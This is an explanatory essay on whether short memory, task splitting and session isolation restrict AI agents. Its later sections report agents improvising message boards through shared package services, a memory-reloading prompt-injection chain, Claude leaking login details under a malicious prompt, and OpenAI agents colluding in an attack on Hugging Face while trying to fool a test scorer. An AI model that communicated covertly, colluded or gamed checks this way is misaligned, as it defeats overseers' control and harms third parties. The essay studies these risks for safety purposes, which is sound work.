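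This arrangement keeps long text out of the window so that the model has to use variables and sub-calls. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) describes one implementation, which cuts off the output of each program at 20,000 characters, or very roughly 5,000 tokens of English. In the million-token example, such an agent would be much less likely to lose a fact permanently, because it could search a document again after forgetting what was in it.

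More elaborate use of the method doesn't always help. Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, tested it with two open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, on two sets of long-text problems. One level of sub-calls improved accuracy on complex reasoning. It made simple retrieval worse, however, and letting the sub-calls make their own sub-calls also reduced performance. In one comparison the running time rose from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds, nearly a hundredfold. An agent can get around a small window this way, but it may pay heavily in time and computing power. (Sub-calls can also run in parallel, which raises separate questions about dividing up work.)

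### What compression leaves out

An agent that compacts its own context has to decide what to keep before it knows what it will need. Anthropic described these decisions as irreversible unless the harness also stores the original text. Anthropic's hosted service stores it in a permanent log.

Waites built a compaction system in which a second program monitors how full the agent's context window is. When usage passes a threshold, the program pauses the agent, has another model summarise the contents, replaces them with the summary and lets the agent continue. In one test, this reduced 3,404 tokens to 541.

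Waites then asked the agent whether it had been through compaction, and it said no. It described the summary in its window accurately but said it was a briefing from the start of the conversation. Once the harness told it how many times compaction had occurred, it answered correctly. The demonstration was informal, but it points to a real difficulty, because an agent that doesn't know it is working from a summary has no reason to suspect that something important is missing.

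Short memory can cause honest mistakes as well as limit plans, because the missing item could be a warning. Waites describes someone who tells a chatbot about a gambling problem and then talks about sport for four hours. After several rounds of compaction, the summary may contain only the sport, and the chatbot may offer betting tips. A maintenance agent could lose an instruction to leave the customer database alone in the same way.

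One partial solution is to pin important documents so that the harness restores them word for word after each compaction. However, somebody still has to recognise which documents are important, and pinned text takes up part of the window. A very small window may not have room for all the warnings and the work.

### When short memory really is a limit

Short memory limits an agent most when the agent can't store anything for later sessions. Deleting its notes isn't enough to ensure this, because the agent could also leave information in the files it edits, its messages or other output that a later session will read. If the harness discards the agent's working copy after each session and passes on nothing, every session starts the task from the beginning, and a task that doesn't fit in one context window will stay unfinished.

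Some information also can't be made short enough to pass on. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, a 500-token note can carry at most 500 × log₂ 100,000, or about 8,300 bits. A list of 300 random ten-digit numbers contains nearly 10,000 bits, so no agent, however capable, can fit it into the note. Ordinary documents are far more compressible, and an agent that can reopen the original list only has to note where to find it. The limit is strict when the information appears only once, as in a live stream of measurements. It is also a problem when nobody can tell in advance which details will matter.

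Skills that an agent has to learn by practice may be even harder to write down. In the load-carrying problem, the cart's one bit recorded which part of the trip it was on, but its skill at using that bit was stored in a table of values built up over as many as 1,000 trials. If someone erased the table and kept the bit, the cart would have to learn the task again. Today's agents similarly start each session with the same weights, so practice in one session improves the next only through what the agent wrote down.

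Short memory is less of a barrier when an agent can turn what it has learned into instructions or software. Because Anthropic's harness included a start-up script, the agent didn't have to work out how to run the website again in every later session. But some skills, such as judging from many small cues when a negotiation is about to fail, probably can't be written down as a page of advice. Short memory would prevent the agent from becoming an expert in these skills through experience, though it could still use whatever ability it acquired in training.

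### Banning notes or shrinking the window

When an agent can keep notes, shrinking its context window increases the number of handoffs between sessions and gradually lowers its chance of success. Banning notes has little effect on tasks that fit in one session but makes larger tasks much harder. Without notes, an agent with a million-token window might still complete most of the reading example in one session, but one with an 8,000-token window would see at most 0.8% of the material in each session and have no information about the rest.

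The ban also means that every session has to begin by working out where the task stands. On a developer blog run by Microsoft (2026), one programmer estimated that restarting an agent without notes took five to ten minutes and more than 12,000 tokens each time, mostly because the agent searched through files to rediscover what it had been doing. This is one person's estimate from a week of work, but at that rate the agent in the example, with its 8,000-token window, would run out of room before it had found its place in the task.

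Banning notes between sessions limits a capable agent more than shrinking its context window does, because skill at writing notes doesn't help if the notes never reach the next session. But the ban is harder to enforce, since a developer can set the window's size exactly but can't easily list every place where one session might leave something for another, on purpose or by accident.

A different advantage of a small window with notes is that a long plan has to pass through text people can inspect. In the reading example, if half of each session's 1,000-token allowance is used for writing, the 142 notes contain at most 71,000 tokens, or roughly 53,000 words, which a person could read in a working day. Reading them is useful only if the notes mean what they appear to mean and the agent has no other record.

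Most useful work leaves such a record, as the repaired code did for the maintenance agent on day 17. The company could keep later sessions from using that record only by hiding the current code from them, and then they couldn't maintain it.

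## Does dividing a task into small pieces limit what the whole can do?

Dividing a task among separate sessions limits the information available to each session and what it can do, but it doesn't reliably limit what the sessions can do together. A session with a small context window and no notes can still contribute to a task it could never finish alone, as long as something else divides up the work and combines the results. Many short sessions can accomplish more than one long session when the pieces are easy to check and need little background, but they tend to do worse when each piece depends on decisions made in the others.

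### How a divided task works

A divided task usually goes through four steps:

1. Split. A planner breaks the task into pieces and decides what each session needs to know.
2. Solve. Each session works on its own piece without seeing the rest.
3. Check. A test, a person or another session looks for mistakes.
4. Recombine. The harness joins the accepted results and works out what is left to do.

The overall plan has to be held somewhere, whether by a person, an ordinary program, another model, or a set of files that every session reads. An ordinary program has no aims of its own, but it can only carry out a plan that somebody thought of in advance. A model can revise the plan when something goes wrong, but it needs the results from all the pieces to do so, which brings back the problem of the coordinating program in the maintenance example.

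How much the planner must know depends on the task. A list of packages is enough if the updates don't affect each other, but not if two programs share a package.

### A million moves without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that divides a task almost as finely as possible by giving each session a single step. The paper tests MAKER on Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks, the shortest solution takes 2^*D* − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575.

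Models do badly at this puzzle when they attempt it in one long run. Earlier research found that leading models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but beyond that their success rate fell to zero. A model that gets 1% of moves wrong will typically fail after about a hundred moves.

MAKER used gpt-4.1-mini, a fairly small OpenAI model. Each session received a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It had to reply with the next move and the position that would result. The harness handled each move as follows:

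1. It put the same question to at least three sessions.
2. It discarded any reply that was badly formatted or ran past 750 tokens, since such replies were wrong more often.
3. It counted the other replies as votes, and accepted the first answer to lead every other answer by three votes.
4. It passed the resulting position on to the sessions responsible for the next move.

The system solved the whole puzzle with no errors. Nearly all the steps needed only a few votes, though one took 18 rounds. More advanced models would have cost thousands of dollars more, and they weren't much more accurate on single moves.

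### Why a few votes are enough

Suppose each vote is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. If the first answer to lead by *k* votes wins, the chance of accepting the wrong one is

1 / (1 + (*p* / (1 − *p*))^*k*)

If votes are right 99% of the time, this is about (1/99)^*k*. Each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong result about 99 times less likely. Over a million steps, the results are:

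| Required lead (*k*) | Chance that a step goes wrong | Expected wrong steps in a million | Chance of no errors at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | 102 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 1 | 36% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

Raising the lead from three to four takes only about one more vote per step. In the experiment, roughly one in a thousand of the shorter replies was wrong, and at that rate a lead of three gives about a 99.9% chance of a perfect run. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs just a few more votes per step.

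The method depends on keeping the pieces small. A session that gets a single move right 99% of the time would get 100 in a row right only 37% of the time, and 1,000 in a row about 0.004% of the time. Voting on answers that long would take far too many attempts, because almost none would be correct.

The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful when every session uses the same model weights. If the model is wrong 60% of the time on one step, more voting makes the result worse. The wrong answer wins 77% of the time when the required lead is three votes, and 84% when it is four. One such step in a million is enough to ruin the solution.

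Meyerson and colleagues tested for shared errors by running the model twice on 10,000 random steps, and found no step that it got wrong both times. But in the full puzzle, the first two votes were both wrong more often than chance would predict, especially when the harness tried to repair badly formatted replies. Discarding those replies reduced the problem. Rewording the question for each session or using several different models might reduce it further. Sessions deciding whether a software update is safe seem more likely to make the same mistake than sessions moving disks.

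### Who supplied the plan

In MAKER, the researchers put the strategy for solving the puzzle in every prompt to test whether models could carry out a plan, separately from whether they could invent one. Towers of Hanoi is also unusually easy to hand over, since the next session needs only the position and the last move. The equivalent for a software project would be all of the code and the reasons it was written that way.

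Voting doesn't protect against a bad plan. If the strategy in the prompt had been wrong, the sessions could have agreed on the wrong move every time.

In a more general version, some agents split a problem in two, others voted on the proposed splits, and others solved the parts and combined the answers. Meyerson and colleagues reported promising early results on multiplying large numbers. They left open whether important real problems can be divided into such small pieces, and whether anyone could find the right way to divide them at a reasonable cost.

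They also argued that extreme fragmentation could make AI safer. A session that receives little information and can affect very little is easier to sandbox and audit, and sessions that run independently have less opportunity to collude. These benefits are plausible, but they apply to the individual session. In the same experiment, a model that would probably have made an error within a few thousand moves on its own produced more than a million correct moves when the task was divided among many sessions, so a developer who judged the system by what one session could do would have badly underestimated it.

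A session given only one step also can't tell what the whole task is for. If the plan is harmful, the sessions carrying it out may have no way to detect that, so training them to refuse harmful requests offers less protection, and somebody has to check the plan itself.

### Sixteen agents write a compiler

Software projects are much less tidy than a puzzle. In early 2026 the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a very simple arrangement with no agent in charge. Each session started in a fresh, sealed-off workspace and chose its own task, usually the most obvious unsolved problem. It claimed the task by putting a file in a shared folder, did the work, merged its changes with the other sessions' work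 and removed the file. Handoff notes and the shared code were the only links between sessions.

Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, which cost just under $20,000. They produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux operating system for three processor families. It passed 99% of the tests in most standard test suites.

The tests filled much of a manager's role. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment, so that an agent starting a new session could find out for itself what was broken. When hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one.

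This stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which was effectively "one giant task". Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents were no more use than one. Carlini got around this by using GCC, an established compiler known to work. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault had to be in that selection, and the test could narrow it down further. The agents could then work on different bugs in different files. Some pairs of files still failed together even though each worked separately, and Carlini needed another technique to find them.

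The finished compiler has clear weaknesses. It relies on GCC for a component that Linux needs to start on ordinary PC processors, and its own assembler and linker, which handle the last stages of producing a program, are unreliable. It produces less efficient programs than GCC does with all optimisations switched off. New features and fixes often broke things that had worked before, a typical problem when each worker knows only part of a system. Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* quotes a review by the compiler expert Chris Lattner, who called the compiler a "competent textbook implementation".

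It is hard to tell how much of this success came from dividing the work. Opus 4.5, the previous model, had written a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any big real-world project, so some of the improvement came from the newer model. Carlini reports no single-agent run with the same budget. A compiler is also a favourable task, because good test suites already exist and GCC can supply the right answer on demand.

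### People working in ten-minute shifts

The research organisation Ought had tried something similar with people. It studied "factored cognition", the idea that people or machines could solve hard problems by dividing the thinking into small pieces, each handled by someone who sees little of the rest. In Mosaic, one of its web apps, participants had to break a question into smaller questions, and those into smaller ones again. Ought's *Progress update* (2018) describes a second project, Relay, in which Ought dropped this structure to find out how people would choose to divide a problem. Each participant had ten minutes to work on a programming or maths problem before the next person took over.

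A participant quoted in *Solving math problems by relay* recalled a problem about prime numbers that required a fast primality test, which someone could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. The participant also said the experience had changed how they documented their own projects, so they could resume them more quickly. Both remarks fit what happened with the compiler, where a well-defined piece needed little context and everything else depended on good notes. But they are one person's recollections, and the discussion treats any single experiment of this kind as a small data point.

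### When the pieces depend on each other

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured how much the type of task matters by comparing single agents with four kinds of team, in 260 combinations of model, team and task. Every arrangement had the same tools, prompts and computing budget.

A team of agents with a coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides neatly into parts. A team whose members talked directly to each other scored 9.2% higher than a single agent on web browsing. Every kind of team scored lower than a single agent, by 39% to 70%, on a planning game whose steps have to satisfy constraints in sequence.

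Towers of Hanoi is also strictly sequential, and MAKER solved it perfectly. MAKER probably did better than the agents in the planning game because its sessions received the strategy and the full position, and its harness could collect as many votes as it needed. The agents in the planning game had to make the plan themselves, split a fixed budget, and spend part of it on messages to each other. A developer with a larger budget might therefore avoid some of the loss.

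Checking also limited errors, which were amplified 17.2 times in teams whose members worked separately and pooled their results unchecked, compared with 4.4 times when a coordinator checked the work first. Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to reduce performance on tasks where a single agent already scored above about 45%. If that holds for later models, teams will beat single agents on fewer tasks. The 45% figure is a rough guide, because their statistical model accounted for only about 37% of the variation in performance.

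Coordination also takes more work as a team grows. With *n* agents, *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs might need to communicate, which is 28 pairs for 8 agents and 496 for 32. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had teams of various sizes build web applications and found that the number of tokens used per agent was lowest at around eight agents. This measures token use rather than quality, and the total number of tokens rose with every agent added. They then designed a team in which most communication went through a coordinator, which put most of the information back in one place. This team matched existing systems on quality and used a similar number of tokens, but took longer.

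### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Splitting up instructions can cause trouble even when the model never loses any of them. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took complete instructions for six kinds of task, including programming and arithmetic, and broke them into short messages. In one arithmetic problem, they first asked how long it would take someone to get ready for a snowball fight, then used later messages to give the number of snowballs he needed, how fast he could make them and how fast they melted.

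Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores were 39% lower on average when the instruction was split across several messages than when it was given all at once. Scores fell even though a model could answer several times during a conversation and needed only one correct answer. When all the pieces arrived in a single message, models kept about 95% of their original score, so rewording wasn't the main cause. Their best results got only moderately worse, but the gap between their best and worst results more than doubled. Models tended to guess the missing details, give a complete answer too soon and then stick to it.

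All of this happened in one conversation, with every earlier message still in the context window, so the 39% loss doesn't measure how much a team of separate sessions would lose. Separate sessions could do worse, since a vital detail might never reach the session that needs it, or better, since a fresh session doesn't carry over a bad first guess. GPT-4o scored 93.0 with full instructions and 59.1 when they came in pieces across several messages. Repeating everything in one last message raised its score only to 76.6, but giving it all the pieces in a single message at the start produced 90.9. Laban and colleagues advise users to gather their requirements and start a new conversation, which amounts to using session isolation to improve the work.

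Newer models still have this weakness, though it has shrunk a little. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the tests on later models and found an average drop of 33%. Some models lost only 10–20% on Python programming tasks. Letting the model look things up doesn't seem to help enough either. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (2026) found that scores fell with every document retrieval method it tested, partly because a fragment of a question turns up different documents from the full question.

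A smaller context window only partly offsets the drop in performance when a model receives a task in stages. In *FronTalk* (2026), a test of website programming, reducing Claude Sonnet 4's token limit from 30,000 to 10,000 raised one of its scores on staged requests from 42.0 to 47.8. The model scored 76.1 when it received everything at once.

Small pieces of work can also add up to a damaged whole if nobody checks them along the way. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, had 19 models carry out long series of edits on documents from 52 professional fields. Even the best models corrupted an average of 25% of the content after 20 edits. The damage came from rare but severe errors that later edits built on, rather than from an even loss of about 1.4% per edit, which a reader could easily miss.

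### Tasks that fragmentation restrains and tasks it speeds up

Splitting up a task is most limiting when its parts constrain each other, the plan has to change as the work proceeds, and nobody can tell whether a piece is right until the whole is finished. System design and long negotiations are often like this. Splitting speeds up work that consists of many separate items, such as translating a document sentence by sentence. Laban and colleagues found no drop in performance when they delivered a translation task in pieces. Splitting can also make a long sequence of steps more reliable if the plan is sound and everything each session needs fits in a short message.

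How well a task divides doesn't depend on whether it is harmful. Writing fraudulent emails to 10,000 people divides as easily as translating 10,000 sentences, and dividing the work would probably help with both. Lying consistently to one person for a month is much harder to divide, as is running an honest project for a month.

An indivisible task can also become divisible. The work of compiling the Linux kernel could not be split among agents until Carlini thought of mixing in files compiled by GCC, which let 16 agents work on it at once. A person found that split, but if models learn to find such splits themselves, developers will have less reason to assume that a team of agents can't do a task just because no one has divided it yet.

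## Do isolated sessions stay isolated?

Separate sessions are often not fully isolated, even when nobody has given them a way to communicate. One session can leave something in a shared environment for another to find. Memory features and project files can carry text from one session into every later one. And because copies of a model have identical weights, they may make the same choice without exchanging a message. A developer can close off shared environments and memory, though this makes the system less useful, but the copies will still be similar as long as the sessions run the same model.

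### Notes left in a shared environment

Developers usually isolate a session by running it in a container, a sealed-off workspace with its own files. But most useful sessions need something from outside the container, such as software packages or a company's code, and many sessions may get these from the same place. If one session can change anything there that another can see, the two can communicate.

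OpenAI describes a case from May 2026, when it was training models in separate containers. One agent needed a file it couldn't reach and reasoned that an agent in another environment might have it. It used a shared service that supplied software packages to leave a note asking for the file. The next day, other agents began finding notes like this one and adding their own. The agents gradually turned the service into a message board, using the ordinary access OpenAI had given them for installing packages.

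In other training runs, OpenAI found agents writing notes into shared systems for their own use, often as external memory. Other agents that found the notes sometimes inferred that they weren't alone and could use the system to collaborate. A rule against messaging might not have prevented this, because the agent that wrote the notes may not have been trying to reach anyone.

### Memory that reloads

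A product can delete an agent's files after every session and still carry text into the next one. Anthropic gives several examples: memory features, instruction files that a programming agent reads when it starts work on a project, folders the user has shared with the agent, and the saved state of scheduled agents. Such sources supply a growing share of what agents have in their context windows. They save the agent from having to rediscover everything, but they can also make a single prompt injection permanent:

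1. In one session, the agent reads a file or web page that contains planted instructions.
2. It saves some of that text to memory, perhaps as a useful tip.
3. The session ends and the harness discards the context window.
4. A new session starts, and the harness loads the memory with the planted text in it.
5. The agent may follow the instructions, or copy them into further notes.

After step 2, the attack no longer depends on the original page. If someone corrects the poisoned release notes on day 5, the maintenance agent's notebook may still contain the instructions on day 20. By then they look like the agent's own notes, and the log for day 20 may contain nothing that leads back to the release notes. Anthropic compares this to the methods intruders use to keep access to a computer after breaking in.

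Reloading also gives a weak attack many chances to work. If planted text has a 0.1% chance of succeeding each time an agent reads it, and the agent starts one session a day, the chance of at least one success in a year is 1 − 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 31%. The real figure is probably lower, because readings by the same model aren't independent, but still likely well above 0.1%.

Shared memory makes the damage harder to undo. With one agent, the company can restore a copy of the notebook from before the attack, losing a few days of legitimate notes. With many agents, it also has to trace which sessions read the bad entry and what each of them wrote or did afterwards. Jing and colleagues suggest that giving agents separate memories may be a more durable defence than filtering prompts. Anthropic expects that programs that check memory at the start of a session will need to become more common, though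 these, like other monitors, will sometimes miss something.

A workplace chat can carry information between sessions, as a memory feature does. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tested whether an employee could be tricked into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. The trick worked, and staff posted the prompt in the company's internal chat to discuss it. Somebody then pointed out that some of Anthropic's agents read that chat, so the staff added a distinctive string to the thread that would help them notice if an agent picked it up.

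### Copies that choose alike

The same exercise shows that copies can fail in the same way without communicating. Anthropic ran the malicious prompt 25 times, and in 24 runs Claude sent confidential login details to an outside address. An attacker who finds a prompt that works on one session has probably found one that works on most.

Failing alike isn't coordination, but the same similarity could help copies coordinate. Suppose there are 500 places where a session could leave a note, and two sessions each pick one. If they choose at random, they pick the same place 0.2% of the time. In general, if the model picks place *i* with probability *pᵢ*, the chance that two copies match is

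*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*₅₀₀²

If a model picks the same place 60% of the time, two copies will both pick it 36% of the time. Out of 100 copies, about 60 will go there, which is enough for it to work as a message board. This is probably part of why agents read the notes in OpenAI's package service. Agents that were stuck in similar ways had few tools to try and tended to try the same ones first.

However, sessions with identical weights can't use those weights to share anything new, such as a password that one session has discovered, so closing the channels between them still prevents a great deal.

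Training can weaken even this restriction, because past sessions can influence the weights used in future ones. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool. It found that in rare cases agents had also learned to improvise channels when the tool was switched off, and that training had reinforced this. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data agents weren't supposed to share, rose sharply. Deleting the messages afterwards wouldn't remove behaviour the model had already learned.

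### Drexler's case that collusion is fragile

Communication between sessions is most dangerous if the sessions use it to deceive the people in charge of them. Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that developers can readily prevent such collusion, even among systems far more capable than people. He had in mind question-answering systems in which some propose answers and others look for faults in those answers. A deception has to get past all the critics, since any one of them might expose it.

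If 20 critics each have an independent 20% chance of exposing a lie, the lie survives about 1% of the time (0.8²⁰). But if the critics are copies that always react alike, 20 are no better than one, and the lie survives 80% of the time. The argument depends on how different the critics are as well as how many there are.

Drexler listed five conditions that make collusion easier and five opposites that disrupt it. His restatement, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, adds a condition about communication:

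| | Makes collusion easier | Disrupts collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many |
| Effect of one that won't take part | Collusion still works | Collusion fails |
| Likeness | Shared histories and aims | Different histories and opposed aims |
| Communication | Any two can exchange information | Information flows only through limited channels |
| Decisions | Repeated, with actions that others can see | Made once, with little that others can see |
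| Knowledge of the situation | All know these circumstances, and know that the others do | Systems lack shared knowledge of facts that matter to strategy |

He thought developers would have ordinary practical reasons to create the disruptive conditions. Using a variety of systems improves answers, and a variety of critics catches more mistakes. Fresh restarts, which he already favoured for their consistency, also keep each system from knowing about earlier decisions. His argument therefore relied on session isolation and short memory together with differences between the systems.

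Drexler also considered a worst case in which isolated superintelligent systems infer that others like them exist and decide to cooperate without any contact. He argued that systems capable of this inference would also infer that systems unlike them exist, including judges and competitors whose job is to catch them. They would then see that joint deception was risky or impossible.

### Yudkowsky's reply and the problem of copies

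Eliezer Yudkowsky, who played the boxed AI in the role-plays described earlier, disagreed in an online discussion in 2022. He argued that if 20 systems much cleverer than people can all do better by cooperating, people shouldn't expect to set up a situation in which the systems won't cooperate. Each system could work out how the others were likely to reason, and cooperate if enough of them seemed likely to do the same. They wouldn't need similar aims, because as long as their aims weren't directly opposed, they could all gain from a deal that left people out.

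Drexler didn't think this was enough to rule out his approach. He believed that dismissing a promising way to control AI required something close to a proof, and that general remarks about clever systems rested on unstated assumptions.

Yudkowsky granted that developers might be able to keep weaker systems from cooperating, but he doubted that those systems could do enough to protect the world from stronger ones built soon afterwards. Drexler answered that systems with bounded tasks could still be excellent at engineering and planning, and could help people build strong defences in advance. They disagreed both about whether clever systems would collude and about how much systems can accomplish while people can still keep them apart.

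Another participant said that copies of one system, even without extraordinary intelligence, may have no reason to betray each other if each expects the others to decide as it does, and that nobody knew how to build a system that would treat its copy as a stranger. The participant also doubted that developers could restrict communication among models that work over the internet, where much of their commercial value lies. Language models trained on much of the same text also already share a great deal of knowledge.

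Drexler accepted that copies will give the same deceptive answer to the same question, and that they might support each other's deceptions when the questions differ. For some purposes, he said, people should count any number of copies as a single source. But he thought several measures would still work:

- Limiting communication prevents copies from coordinating on anything that requires new information.
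- Withholding a shared clock makes it hard for them to time their actions together.
- Restarting a copy many times from the same saved state lets auditors see how it behaves under different conditions, which makes some deceptions risky.
- Giving the important checks to systems that aren't copies avoids the problem altogether.

He also pointed out that he had claimed only that some arrangement of systems would prevent collusion, so an example of one that didn't could not refute him. The participant replied that people choosing between safety methods need to know how likely each is to work in practice. That seems right for a developer deciding whether to rely on separate sessions. Drexler's argument gives such a developer good reason to use different models as critics, but much less reason to trust a large group of copies.

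### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately joined in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI investigated and also gave access to researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), analyses about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, as well as the messages the agents exchanged.

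The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a given weakness in a piece of software. OpenAI ran each attempt in its own container, and the agents were supposed to have no contact with each other. The containers had no direct internet connection and got their software packages from an internal service. OpenAI intended this setup to let agents install what they needed while preventing uncontrolled network activity and making what they did on the network traceable. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products.

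OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into parts of the company's live systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Isolation failed because the small minority of agents that used the board was enough to organise an attack.

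Impossible tasks seem to have driven much of this. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. When agents couldn't solve a task, they looked for ways to fool the scoring program. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack grew out of this search, and that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions to the tasks. Either way, the agents were trying to score well on the test, and neither investigation describes a wider plan against people.

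The agents also knew that the attack was outside their task. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents joined because they thought the research would be useful to the group and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined it.

Communication let the agents do things that a single session probably couldn't have done, even with much more time. One agent became a coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments, which others often divided further. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, so that the rest could learn from the result. Agents also arranged for information to reach the board after their own runs had ended. But they duplicated work and got into conflicts, and by 13 July they hadn't found the general way of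 fooling the scorer they were looking for. Much of the effort was unnecessary, because they were trying to get past a check on their transcripts that OpenAI hadn't implemented.

Wijk and colleagues note that a container reset would have wiped an agent's memory back to an earlier state but left its messages on the board for the others to read. Ending sessions appeared to help. Activity fell after many runs stopped on 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators the researchers had identified, although the agents' lack of useful results also contributed.

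OpenAI closed the first message board on 5 July by taking the compromised package service offline, and it tightened access to the service. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found a new way to leave messages. Their model had been trained while the first board existed, which may help explain why they returned to the idea so quickly.

OpenAI concluded that cutting a session's direct connection to the internet isn't enough if the session can reach shared services that have their own connections. It now wants several independent barriers, so that a failure in one doesn't expose everything else, and it has removed the package service from this environment. It doesn't regard communication between agents as a problem in itself. It also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to use the board, so limiting session length may help even when the barriers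 between sessions are imperfect.

These numbers don't measure how often agents in ordinary products would behave this way. The test asked for hacking, many tasks were impossible, and about 95% of the participants ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. In OpenAI's follow-up tests, using the software and standing instructions from its products reduced attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But the research model wasn't unusually large, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls it comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, the publicly released model that the other 5% ran on. Wijk and colleagues also mention reports of improvised message boards among other companies' agents.

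### Which of Drexler's conditions do current systems meet?

The ExploitGym agents met Drexler's condition about numbers, but this gave little protection because the attack didn't require every agent to take part. They came nowhere near meeting his condition about likeness, because nearly all the participants were copies of one model and many faced the same kind of impossible task. Teams in ordinary use are often just as uniform. The 16 agents that wrote the C compiler, for example, all ran on Claude Opus 4.6.

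OpenAI tried to meet the condition about communication but failed. The agents also made repeated decisions over several days and could read about each other's actions on the board. A chatbot that answers one question and keeps no memory comes much closer to the single decisions Drexler described, but companies are increasingly selling agents that work for hours and remember earlier sessions.

The agents lacked some strategically important knowledge, since they were wrong about how OpenAI scored them. This made their cooperation less effective but didn't prevent it. The board also let them build up the shared knowledge that Drexler wanted to withhold.

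The incident didn't test Drexler's proposed design, because OpenAI hadn't set up competing systems with opposed aims and assigned some to expose the others. It is stronger evidence against his expectation that normal engineering would tend to produce the conditions the design needs. Using one model for everything is cheaper and simpler than maintaining a varied collection, and shared services are convenient.

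There was too much material for people to read, so Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse most of it, even though agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. They didn't notice it lying, but it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. A model from another company would have fitted Drexler's conditions better, but OpenAI might have been reluctant to allow that, since it would have meant giving a competitor's model the private reasoning of its own unreleased model.

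## Does forgetting also shorten an agent's aims?

Forgetting shortens an agent's aims only if those aims came from the text it forgets. A developer can limit how much of the past an agent can draw on without limiting how far into the future its aims extend. Clearing the context window removes some unwanted behaviour, including goals the agent gradually adopted during a long session, but any tendency in the model's weights returns in each new session.

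### Remembering one session and caring about one session

The software maintenance agent could combine memory and aims in four ways:

| | Cares only about this session's result | Cares about later results too |
|---|---|---|
| **Remembers only this session** | Has no notes and tries only to get one package through its tests | Has no notes, but leaves a spare login that later sessions could use |
| **Remembers earlier sessions** | Looks up last month's repairs to get today's package through its tests | Uses its notebook to carry out a plan that takes a month |

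An agent could work towards something it won't remember. A person with severe amnesia can still want their children to do well, and may put money aside for them when the chance comes up. The agent that leaves a spare login doesn't have to remember doing so, as long as a later session finds the login and has the same use for it. This is fairly likely when both sessions run on the same weights and tend to choose alike.

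A reset moves an agent from the bottom row of the table to the top, but not from the right-hand column to the left. It can make a long-term aim harder to achieve, as DeChant argued about sustained deception, but it doesn't remove the aim.

### A boxed agent that cares about one episode

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, designed a theoretical agent with a long memory and a short aim. They called it BoMAI, for "boxed myopic artificial intelligence". It runs on a computer in a sealed room and works in episodes:

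1. A human operator enters the room and starts an episode, which locks the door.
2. At each step, BoMAI prints some text on a screen. The operator types a reply and gives a reward between 0 and 1.
3. If the operator presses the button to leave early, the computer ends the episode before the door opens and records a reward of 0 for every remaining step.
4. The next episode begins only when an operator comes back and starts it.

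In an episode with *m* steps, numbered from 0, BoMAI chooses its action at step *j* to maximise the expected value of

*r*ⱼ + *r*ⱼ₊₁ + … + *r*ₘ₋₁

where each *r* is the reward at one step. The sum stops at the end of the episode, so rewards in later episodes count for nothing.

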